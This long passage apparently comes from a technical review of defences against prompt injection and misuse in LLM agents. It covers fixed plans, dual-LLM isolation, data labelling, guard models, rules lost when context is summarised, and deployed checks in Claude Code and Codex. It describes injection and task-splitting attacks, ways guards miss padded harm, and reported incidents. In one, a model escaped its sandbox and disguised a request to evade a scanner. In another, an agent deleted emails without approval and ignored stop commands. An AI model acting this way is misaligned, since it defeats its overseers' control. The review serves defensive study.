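### Fixing the plan before opening the ticket

In the plan-then-execute design, the agent writes its full list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. For ticket 6,204, the plan might be:

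1. Call `read_ticket` for number 6204.
2. Call `lookup_customer` for the account that filed it.
3. Call `issue_refund` for that order, with the amount left blank.
4. Call `send_email` to the address on the account, with the message left blank.

The retailer's code then runs only those calls. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) adds a check of the plan against fixed policies before the first call, and the plan can't change after that.

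The note can't make the agent email an outside address, because the plan has no such step. But it can still influence what fills the plan's blanks, so the amount might come out as £500. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that emails today's calendar to the user's boss. An injected calendar entry can change anything in the message but not the recipient.

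A fixed plan also works poorly for the retailer's queue, because the agent has to commit to a refund before finding out whether the customer wants one. The plan could include a condition, such as "if the goods arrived damaged", but then whether the refund goes ahead depends on the text of the ticket.

### Giving the ticket to a model without tools

The dual-LLM design, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, splits the work between two models. A privileged model has the tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. Ordinary code, called the orchestrator, passes values between them:

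1. The privileged model asks for ticket 6,204. The orchestrator fetches it and returns only a name, `$TICKET`.
2. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to find the requested refund in `$TICKET`. The orchestrator stores the answer as `$AMOUNT`.
3. The privileged model calls `issue_refund` with `$AMOUNT`, without knowing what it contains.
4. The orchestrator replaces the name with the actual value and runs the call.

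The planted note may cause the quarantined model to answer "500", but that model can't send an email, and the note never reaches the model that can. The design therefore protects the choice of tools but not the accuracy of the values, so the retailer still needs its rule that compares the refund with the order total.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, extends this approach. The privileged model writes a short program from the user's request and, as with a fixed plan, finishes it before any untrusted data arrives. A special interpreter then runs the program and enforces policies on where each piece of data may go.

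Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe a simpler variant, similar to the fixed-format answers suggested earlier for the overnight batch job. A separate model with no tools reads each document in isolation and returns an answer in a narrow format, such as yes or no, and a later stage uses only those answers. The note in ticket 6,204 could then make the answer for that ticket wrong, but it couldn't affect ticket 6,205 or pass any text to the agent.

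### Tracking where each value came from

Microsoft's FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, lets the agent adapt its plan as it learns more. It attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and the confidentiality label lists who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were, and its permitted readers are the people on both lists:

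readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one record, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both records.

The same rule applies to the agent's history. If untrusted text enters it, the whole history becomes untrusted, and so does every tool call that the model then proposes. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. On ticket 6,204 it could work like this:

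1. `read_ticket` returns an account number, which the retailer's system generated and labels as trusted, and the customer's message, which it labels as untrusted. The planning model reads the number but gets only a variable name for the message.
2. It asks a separate model without tools whether the message reports damaged goods. FIDES restricts the answer to yes or no.
3. The planning model reads the answer, "yes". The answer is still untrusted, but the retailer's policy accepts it because one yes or no is very unlikely to carry an injected instruction.
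4. It calls `lookup_customer` with the trusted account number and learns that the order total was £40.
5. It proposes a £40 refund. The policy allows the call because the order and the amount came from trusted data.

Before each call runs, ordinary code applies the policies. Under one policy, an action with consequences can go ahead only if the choice of tool and its arguments are trusted. A £500 refund based on the note would fail that test. Under another, data may go to a set of recipients *R* only if

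*R* ⊆ readers(data),

which means that every recipient is on the list of permitted readers. The outside address isn't on the list for the three customers' records, so FIDES would block the email even if the agent had somehow decided to send it.

These guarantees have limits:

- A customer who lies about a broken kettle still gets £40, because FIDES controls where data comes from and not whether it is true.
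- An injected instruction can distort a summary that the separate model writes, unless the policy also requires the text of the message to be trusted.
- An observer may be able to infer something private from which tools the agent calls, because FIDES tracks the data in the calls but not every influence on their order.
- FIDES assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it doesn't cover the poisoned descriptions that Microsoft has warned about.
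- Somebody has to label the data correctly. If the overnight summary of ticket 6,204 arrived with a "trusted" label, its false approval could justify a refund.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. No real attack succeeded with the policies on, but 21 did with them off, about as many as with Tool Filter. Those attacks succeeded because the planning model could open the variables that hid the text and act on what it read. Hiding the text reduces the number of successful attacks, but only the policy checks guarantee that real attacks fail.

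The next table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. The middle column is for an ordinary agent with the same policy checks but no variables.

| AgentDojo area | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

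FIDES recovers some of the task completion lost to the checks, but it completes an average of 50% of tasks across the four areas, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. Some of the loss comes from GPT-4o's difficulty in using variables. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a stronger reasoning model. The rest of the loss is deliberate, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. The tested version also left out the restricted yes-or-no answers, which might have let the agent complete a few more tasks.

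Later systems track the influence of untrusted data in more detail. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), NeuroTaint follows this data through both the model and ordinary code, while Agent-Sentry tracks whether untrusted sources have influenced the arguments of sensitive calls.

### Designs on open-ended tasks

The designs Li and colleagues tested on AgentDyn include four discussed here. Progent controls which tools the agent may use and updates those permissions during the run. DRIFT starts with a plan and a set of constraints, and a second component approves changes to them. The figures are for GPT-4o.

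| Design | Attack success rate | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 53.3% | 55.5% |
| Tool Filter | 4.2% | 8.3% | 4.9% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| DRIFT | 0.8% | 30.0% | 27.1% |

CaMeL's attack success rate of zero isn't informative here, because the agent completed no tasks. CaMeL fixes its program at the start, but every AgentDyn task requires a change of plan. On AgentDojo, where most plans can be fixed in advance, CaMeL's published results show 54% of tasks completed and no successful attacks. DRIFT completed more than half as many tasks as the unprotected agent while stopping nearly all the attacks, which suggests a design can allow some changes of plan without losing most of its protection. Progent's permissions became less accurate over long runs with many tools, until they blocked nearly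 everything useful.

The test was probably harsher than a live system, because Li and colleagues told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation. A retailer could send blocked calls to an employee, who might approve the legitimate ones. That would recover some tasks, but it would take staff time, and tired reviewers might approve too much.

### Filters or designs

The argument for filters is mainly practical. A developer can put a sanitiser between an existing agent and its tools without rewriting either, and the agent can still change its plan. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that their sanitiser matched CaMeL's attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo, and that the agent completed more tasks with the sanitiser than with CaMeL. Their filters were also faster, taking 3,348 seconds on the banking and Slack tests, compared with 8,417 for CaMeL.

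Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that filters make attacks harder, but argue that no filter built on a language model can guarantee to stop them all. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it and its defences both depend on current models, so they recommend building narrower agents. In the survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) likewise prefer boundaries enforced by the system's structure to instructions in a prompt.

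The sanitiser and FIDES both reduced attack success to zero on AgentDojo, but the sanitiser's result covers only the attacks tested. FIDES blocks forbidden calls based on data labels, so the wording of the injected text doesn't matter as long as the labels and policies are correct. Filters do worse against attackers who adapt to them. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' own test on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, adaptive attacks raised the success rate against the sanitiser from 0% to 30%. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found no such rise for one design-based defence, but those results are preliminary and not peer reviewed.

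How much of the retailer's work a restrictive design would block depends largely on how varied that work is. Refunds for damaged goods follow a few known steps and use data from the retailer's own systems, so the design would block little of that work. It would block far more for an agent that has to do whatever a customer's message asks. That agent might have to rely on a filter for incoming messages and strict rules on the few tools that can do serious damage.

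The wording of the user's request also affects how often attacks succeed. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted requests by how much they leave open. Some specify the action and all its details, others specify the action but take the details from the data, and others let the data determine the action. Attacks succeeded much more often with the last group, which would include "work through the queue". The retailer could instead tell the agent to check each damaged-goods claim against the order and propose a refund no higher than the order total. This instruction is easy to add, and it gives every check on the agent's actions a definite standard to compare them with.

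## Experiments on safety information lost between steps

A clear instruction from the retailer helps a check only if the check receives both the instruction and the history needed to apply it. Information can go missing in four ways. An attacker may spread the harm over steps that each look harmless. The agent may drop a restriction when it summarises its history. One agent may pass work to another without the original limits. Or a guard may receive so much text that it misses the relevant part.

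### Harm spread over several steps

Suppose an employee wants to use a retailer's agent to steal customers' card details. Most filters would catch an open request for that, so the employee makes four separate requests: list customers with recent large orders, draft a message to them about a failed delivery, add a link, and send it. Researchers call this a decomposition attack. A guard that checks each request separately would probably not flag any of the four.

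*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared guards that receive one message with guards that receive the conversation so far. The study used 582 harmful tasks, each split into three to thirteen requests, and 583 harmless ones from *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2025). It also used runs built from AgentDojo in which the agent either followed or ignored an injected instruction.

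The table shows results with the open model Gemma 4 as the guard, at thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless runs. The guard's first flag counts as "in time" if it falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the call that completes the harm. Pramod and colleagues chose the best threshold separately for each measure.

| What the guard reads and judges | Split tasks flagged | Split tasks flagged in time | Injections flagged | Injections flagged in time |
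|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Whole history; the intent behind it | 95.6% | 16.6% | Over the 10% limit | Over the 10% limit |
| Whole history; the agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Quotes that another call picks from the history | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

The guard caught more split tasks when it had access to the history. With injections, the benefit depended on what the guard was set to classify. The harmless runs in the injection test differ from the harmful ones only in that the agent ignored the injected text. A guard that rates the intent of the whole conversation therefore detects an attack in both, and it flagged 63% of the harmless runs even at its least sensitive setting. Mou and colleagues reported a similar fault in many guards.

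Most of the badly timed flags on split tasks came too early, often on preparatory steps. Pramod and colleagues give no credit for these, because a guard that stops runs on little evidence would disrupt ordinary work. But an early flag on a harmful run still prevents the harm, so the "in time" figures may understate the guards' usefulness to a retailer that mainly wants to stop phishing. However, those figures come from thresholds chosen on the test data. With thresholds set on separate data, Gemma's timing score on split tasks fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

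Guards that judge actions also flagged attacks that had already failed. With most of the models tested, they flagged 28% to 48% of runs in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. The benchmark is limited because Gemma 4 wrote all the agents' messages and simulated all the tools, and the main tests include no attacker who adapts to the guard.

A guard that judges each of the agent's actions runs once per agent message, while the version with quotes runs twice. The calls also get longer as the history grows. If each of *n* steps adds *s* tokens, a guard that rereads everything at every step reads

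*s* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

tokens in total. For 50 steps of 500 tokens, that is 637,500 tokens, compared with 25,000 for a guard that reads only the newest step.

### Restrictions that disappear from a summary

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent's history approaches that limit, the software usually asks a model to summarise the work so far and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. Suppose the retailer's manager writes, "Work through the queue, but ask me before refunding more than £100." After sixty tickets, the summary may list the finished tickets but leave out the £100 limit. Neither the agent nor a guard that reads its history then has that instruction.

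*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether seven models still followed a rule after their session history was compacted. Each session began with a rule, such as no purchases above $100, continued with ordinary work, and ended with a request that broke the rule. With the full history, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of runs. Models given no rule took the forbidden action 47% of the time, so compaction removed nearly two thirds of the rules' effect.

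Across compacted runs on five of the models, the agent never broke a rule that was still in the summary, but it broke 38% of the rules that were missing from it. Chen also ruled out history length as the cause of the violations for one model, GLM-5.1, which obeyed the rule every time with an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. With a summary that omitted the rule, GLM-5.1 broke it in 60% of runs. Restoring the rule to the same summary brought the rate back to zero.

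The model that writes the summary may matter more than the one that acts on it. In a smaller test with three models, agents broke the rules 7% to 13% of the time when working from GLM-5.1's summaries, and 33% to 93% of the time when working from summaries by DeepSeek or Claude. A retailer that uses a different model for summaries to save money therefore needs to test that model too.

A company's own rules are most at risk from compaction. It raised violations of these rules by 50 percentage points, and violations of the $100 spending limit by 43 points. Violations of general safety norms, such as not deleting a live database, rose by only 6 points, because models often follow those norms without a reminder. Chen used very short summaries, which probably made the losses worse. As the summary word limit rose from 15 to 300, the share of rules that survived rose from 23% to 88%.

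Estimates of how many restrictions survive compaction vary widely. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) put one restriction in the first user message of histories about 100,000 tokens long, and the compaction methods tested kept it in 17% of cases on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) found that summaries of 44 real coding sessions kept 81% of what users had specified.

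Part of the gap comes from what the studies counted. Salle and colleagues included descriptions of what to build, and summaries lost only 6% of these, compared with 37% of instructions about what to leave alone and 36% of instructions about how to work. Wang and colleagues also made many of their histories by joining separate conversations, so the restriction had little connection with the text around it. The manager's £100 limit is closer to the two kinds of instructions that summaries lost more than a third of the time.

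The loss grows with each compaction, because a later summary can't restore a rule that an earlier one dropped. Salle and colleagues gave coding agents three rules against cheating. On average, about one was missing after the first compaction and nearly two after the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7, although the summary prompt asked for constraints. The missing rules didn't cause the cheating in this experiment, because the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction.

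Ordinary performance tests may not reveal that safety information has been lost. Compacting the context more often had no clear effect on the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its own files, but a rule from the conversation isn't stored anywhere else.

### Keeping restrictions outside the summary

The simplest remedy is to keep the rule out of the text that the model summarises. Chen found no loss when the rule was in the system message, which the software preserved. That works for a standing refund policy, but the manager's £100 limit arrives in a user message.

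For such cases, Chen tested pinning, in which the agent's code stores the rule separately and adds it back word for word after every compaction. This reduced violations to zero on all seven models and added about 47 tokens each time. It didn't make agents overcautious either, as they completed 99% of permitted actions with pinning, compared with 90% when the rule was in the original history.

A rule must be identified before it can be pinned. Wang and colleagues used a small language model to read each user message and copy any restriction into a list, which the code adds after the summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of restrictions. In a test with two possible answers, the share of replies that complied rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%. The extra model took 0.03 seconds for a history with one user message and about 13 seconds for histories averaging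 257 messages.

This model reads only the user's messages, so the note in ticket 6,204 can't add an entry to the list. But the list would also omit a refund policy that the agent retrieved with a tool.

An agent may still ignore a restriction that is in its context. Wang and colleagues based one experiment on a real inbox-deletion incident. A user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and to wait for approval. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted emails without approval before its context was compacted into a summary, but it did in 30 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the instruction. When the user repeated the instruction immediately after compaction, the agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 sessions.

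An agent can also disregard a pinned rule because of other text it reads. When Chen added a message that impersonated the operator and claimed to replace the pinned rules, violations rose from 0% to 17%. Marking the rule as one that the conversation couldn't override lowered the rate only to 10%. The retailer should therefore also enforce the £100 limit inside `issue_refund`, where neither a summary nor a fake update can change it.

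### What agents pass to each other

In the earlier example with three agents, the refunds agent receives only the information that the triage agent passes on. The handoff message may leave out the manager's limit and may include data that the next agent doesn't need. A check on the final reply would miss both problems.

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) wrote 1,000 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work for *AgentLeak*, which measured leaks of private data that the tasks didn't need. Each task had a store of private information, typically 29 items, of which it needed about three. In the runs with several agents, a coordinator delegated work to the others. An unneeded item counted as leaked if it appeared in the final output, in a message between agents or in their shared memory.

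| Where the data appeared | Share of runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final output, one agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, several agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Any of the three, several agents | 68.9% |

Of the runs with several agents, 27.2% leaked data in the final output and another 41.7% leaked it only internally, for a total of 68.9%. An audit of final outputs would therefore miss about 60% of the runs that leaked anything, and would make it look as if using several agents improved privacy. The abstract describes the 41.7% as a share of violations, but it is a share of all runs with several agents.

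El Yagoubi and colleagues count a record as leaked even if it only passes between two agents in the same company, so these figures don't measure how often data reached an outsider. Half of the tasks also included an attack, and the models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Still, internal messages affect how much damage a later mistake can do. If the refunds agent passes on four customers' records when only one is relevant, a single bad call to `send_email` can expose all four.

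Pattern matching, which searches messages for known formats such as account numbers, caught 18% of leaks in El Yagoubi and colleagues' tests, because most were paraphrases. Adding a language model raised the share caught to 93%, with a false positive rate of 4.8%. The retailer could avoid much of the problem by having its code pass an order number, an amount and a reason in fixed fields, with no space for other customers' records.

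*AgentLeak* doesn't measure how often a user's limits disappear in a handoff. The closest evidence comes from the experiments on summaries, because an agent that delegates work also writes a shorter version of the task. The same remedy should work for handoffs. The retailer's code can attach the manager's original request and any pinned limits to every handoff. It can also label each claim with its source, which would show the refunds agent that "supervisor approved £500" came from a customer's ticket.

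### Guard models and long inputs

The retailer might still lose information if it gave the guard everything, because some guards read only part of their input. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) describes a guard that by default reads only the first 256 tokens. In one test, each input contained a retrieved passage followed by a question and an answer for the guard to verify. The limit cut off the question and answer in more than 60% of inputs between 257 and 1,000 tokens long, and in all of the longer ones.

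In an agent's history the newest tool call also comes last, so a guard that cuts off the end of a long input could approve a refund call it never received. Dropping the beginning instead would lose the manager's request. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), most guard models are limited to 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, and an attacker can add harmless text to push a harmful request past that limit.

Guards that read the whole input also miss more harmful content as the input gets longer. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guard configurations on short harmful and harmless samples placed inside neutral Wikipedia text. As the text grew from 256 to about 32,000 words, the share of harmful samples detected fell by 50 percentage points on average, though the decline varied greatly from guard to guard.

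| Guard | Detected at 256 words | At about 4,000 words | At about 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 84% | 81% | 69% |
| Qwen3Guard, strict setting | 88% | 80% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56% | 9% | 7% |
| WildGuard | 86% | 14% | 0.1% |

The main cause was that the harmful text became a smaller part of the input. When Chen and colleagues filled the whole input with copies of the harmful sample, average detection fell only from 85% to 68%, compared with 76% to 25% when they added neutral text. The guards also lost accuracy when the added text was conversations, computer code or Chinese, so Wikipedia's style isn't the reason. The smaller share of harmful text may also help explain why guards missed so many harmful questions in Kim and colleagues' batches.

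On the longest inputs, the test code also couldn't interpret 40% of WildGuard's verdicts. A retailer whose code treats an unreadable verdict as "safe" would fail open on the runs that are hardest to check.

Adding documents can change a guard's verdict even when the documents are harmless. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* found that a large share of these changes turned a right verdict into a wrong one. Having the guard reason for longer or changing its prompt helped only a little. A retailer can check for the same instability without labelling any data by running its guard on tickets with and without their surrounding history and counting how often the verdict changes.

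Splitting long inputs and checking each piece helps with dilution. Chen and colleagues used pieces of 64 to 512 words, depending on the input's length, and flagged the input if any piece was harmful. They left some inputs whole. This raised the average F1 score of six guards, which penalises both misses and false alarms, from 65 to 82 on their main test. An alternative method, adjusting the guards' internal attention, raised it to 76 with little extra computing but requires access to the guards' weights.

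Splitting an agent's history into pieces has two drawbacks. The first is false alarms. A run of 32,000 words makes about 63 pieces of 512 words. If the guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it has a 47% chance of flagging at least one piece in a harmless run. The second is the problem seen with the employee's phishing plan, because each piece may contain too little of the plan to look harmful.

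### Choosing what the guard reads

A guard needs history to judge intent, but each extra page costs money, dilutes the evidence and may carry planted text. The guard with quotes in Pramod and colleagues' test tries to limit these problems by using one call to select relevant passages from the history and another to judge only those passages. The design follows a finding in *How Does Information Access Affect LLM Monitors' Ability to Detect Sabotage?* (Arike, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) that monitors often do better with less information.

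It detected nearly as many split tasks as the guards that judged the whole history, and its timing was the best of the four in the table. But it doesn't save much computing, because the first call still reads the whole history. That history includes the note in ticket 6,204, and if the note misleads the first call, the second call may never receive the evidence.

Another option is to keep a running record of suspicious signs. Pramod and colleagues describe an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026) in which a coding agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Giving the monitors more history didn't help, but a monitor that tracked how suspicion built up caught the hidden task.

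The retailer can do a simple version of this in ordinary code by storing the total refunded to each customer. If the employee tries to get around the manager's £100 limit by asking for five refunds of £90, the second request brings the total to £180, and the code can pause that call for approval. But this check would miss the phishing plan, because a refund total doesn't show what the employee intends to do with a list of customers.

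A running summary could describe such a plan in a few sentences and keep the guard's input short. *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that a summary can drop safety details, and the compaction experiments support this. The guard should therefore receive the pinned restrictions and the exact text of the proposed call along with any summary.

A retailer can also keep the full record and review it less often. *HaloGuard 1.0* recommends a separate background pass to look for attacks that padding or spreading has hidden from the live check. In the earlier example of a 50-step run, a guard that rereads the history after every tenth step reads 75,000 tokens instead of 637,500. But ten calls can run between reviews, so the guard might not find the employee's phishing plan until after customers have received the link. To prevent that, the retailer would have to hold calls to `send_email` until a review had finished,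 at least for messages to many customers at once.

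## Evidence from deployed systems and incident reports

Researchers wrote the tasks and attacks in most of the experiments so far. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published figures from Claude Code and Codex, two agents in daily use that edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. Both products originally asked the user to approve risky actions, and both now have a guard model that can decide instead. Some of the figures come from real work, but each company chose what to measure and publish about its own product. Incident reports cover failures that nobody planned to measure, and they often rely on one person's account.

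### How Claude Code's auto mode checks actions

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, some actions in auto mode run without a check, including read-only tools such as file search, and edits inside the project, which the developer can undo with version control. A classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks most other actions before they run, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. Users can exempt narrow commands, but auto mode suspends any exemption broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.

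The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which could argue for a bad action, or the tool results, which could contain injected instructions. On ticket 6,204, such a classifier would receive "work through the queue", the earlier calls and a proposed refund of £500. The planted note couldn't mislead it, but it also couldn't compare the refund with the £40 order, because that figure came from a tool. Mou and colleagues' guard reads tool results, so it could make that comparison but could also be misled by the note.

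Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. Adding the explanations and tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Given only tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

A separate probe scans tool results for prompt injections. If it finds one, it adds a warning and passes the result on, so the injected text still reaches the agent.

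The classifier has two stages. The first gives a one-word verdict and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the same text before deciding.

| | Real tool calls wrongly blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

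The second stage removes most false alarms but also clears some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. If all 50 calls in a harmless run reached the classifier and its errors were independent, the first stage alone would flag at least one call in 99% of runs. With both stages, that would fall to 18%.

Even then, a false alarm rarely ends the run, because the agent is told why the action was blocked and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user. If there is no user to ask, it ends the process, so an overnight agent built this way could stop partway through the retailer's queue.

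The 17% miss rate is about 9 of 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample contains only actions that an employee rejected or someone flagged later, so it leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. At the retailer, a manager's approval of one £150 refund could similarly be mistaken for approval of the next. Changes to the classifier's prompt haven't solved this without drawbacks that outweighed the benefits.

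Delegation can also make a task look fully authorised when the user never approved it, because the classifier monitoring the second agent receives the main agent's instruction in place of the user's message. Claude Code therefore checks the instruction before handing it over, while the classifier can still compare it with the user's message. It also checks the second agent's actions when the results come back, but this check only adds a warning.

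### The classifier against human approval

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the classifier replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in the earlier post. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it measured. They rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers rejected about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate didn't change with session length.

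Adding these testers to auto mode would have helped very little. They caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, which would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer whose company depends on the result. The 13.6% figure may understate how well people protect their own systems. The experiment also tested approval during a stream of routine prompts, which is quite different from asking an accountant to review five unusual refunds.

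Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been working on riskier systems. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they can't be used as rates for ordinary work.

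Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, tested Anthropic's classifier by adding synthetic attacks to records of real coding sessions, and found weaknesses that Anthropic's own tests had missed. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had already seen some of these attacks. On a separate set it had not seen, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

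The retailer's code could keep planted text away from the guard by withholding the text of the ticket, while still giving the guard the order total from the retailer's own database.

### Codex Auto-review

Codex normally works in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. It has to ask before going beyond those limits. With Auto-review, a second agent answers instead of the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

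- 9,280 stayed within the sandbox's limits and ran without a review.
- The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven.
- After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue.
- After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

Manual approval would have meant 720 interruptions instead of three. But the 99% approval rate doesn't measure accuracy, because all seven denials could have been false alarms, and the snapshot doesn't show whether any of the 713 approved actions was harmful.

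Dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's own traffic, so Trębacz and colleagues measured detection on synthetic cases. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of injected ones that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data. When the injected cases also included destructive deletions and tampering, the denial rate for injected actions fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses too minor to block.

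The reviewer reads more than Anthropic's classifier does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and results. It can also look up missing facts with read-only checks, though it rarely does. Such a reviewer could compare the £500 refund with the order total, but it might also read the planted note. Trębacz and colleagues report that people and automated tools misled the reviewer into approving commands.

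When the reviewer denies an action, Codex is instructed to find a safer alternative and not to seek the same outcome another way. OpenAI's software interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can override a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can still deny the retry.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test both products with 72 injection scenarios, each run ten times. The table, from Anthropic, shows how often the attacks succeeded.

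| Agent | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with three recent Claude models | 0.09% | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Auto-review stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without Auto mode, so its 0% result is weak evidence of how well the classifier works. The test left out safeguards in the companies' own browser tools, and OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

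### OpenAI's monitor for whole sessions

Auto-review examines each request to leave the sandbox separately. OpenAI found this kind of check insufficient when it gave some employees a model built for very long tasks. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one kept trying.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two cases. In one, the user had told the model to post its results only to an internal channel, but the instructions of the public project it was working on called for a public submission. The model followed the project's instructions, and after about an hour it found a weakness in the sandbox and published the results. In the other case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to obtain private solutions to a problem. The model then disguised the part of its request that the scanner had recognised, and stated that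 it was doing so to get past the scanner.

In the second case, each action could pass a check on its own, although together they produced something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to retain instructions better in long sessions and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it grows. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm.

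To test the changes, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that those they missed were all of low severity. It gives no detection rate or false positive rate. The model might not have repeated its earlier behavior in the replays, and OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the monitor's own contribution is unknown.

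The missed actions included a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill. It did no damage because it timed out. The "low severity" rating seems to reflect the outcome more than the attempt, and the next such command might not time out. As of 20 July 2026, OpenAI had observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it began restoring access, but it may have missed some cases.

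### OpenClaw and the deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, lost control of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that was sorting her email. Fortune (2026) reported that she had first tried it on a small test inbox. Her own posts and a screenshot, which Willison (2026) reproduced, give this sequence:

1. Yue asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete in her main inbox, and told it "don't action until I tell you to".
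2. The inbox was so large that the agent's history filled up and the software compacted it.
3. The agent started deleting emails in bulk.
4. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. She then wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" over the next three minutes, but it carried on.
5. She ran to the computer and killed the processes.

The requirement that Yue approve deletions was an instruction in the chat, and evidently no code blocked the delete commands until she agreed. The instruction had worked for weeks on the test inbox because, according to Yue, that inbox was too small to trigger context compaction.

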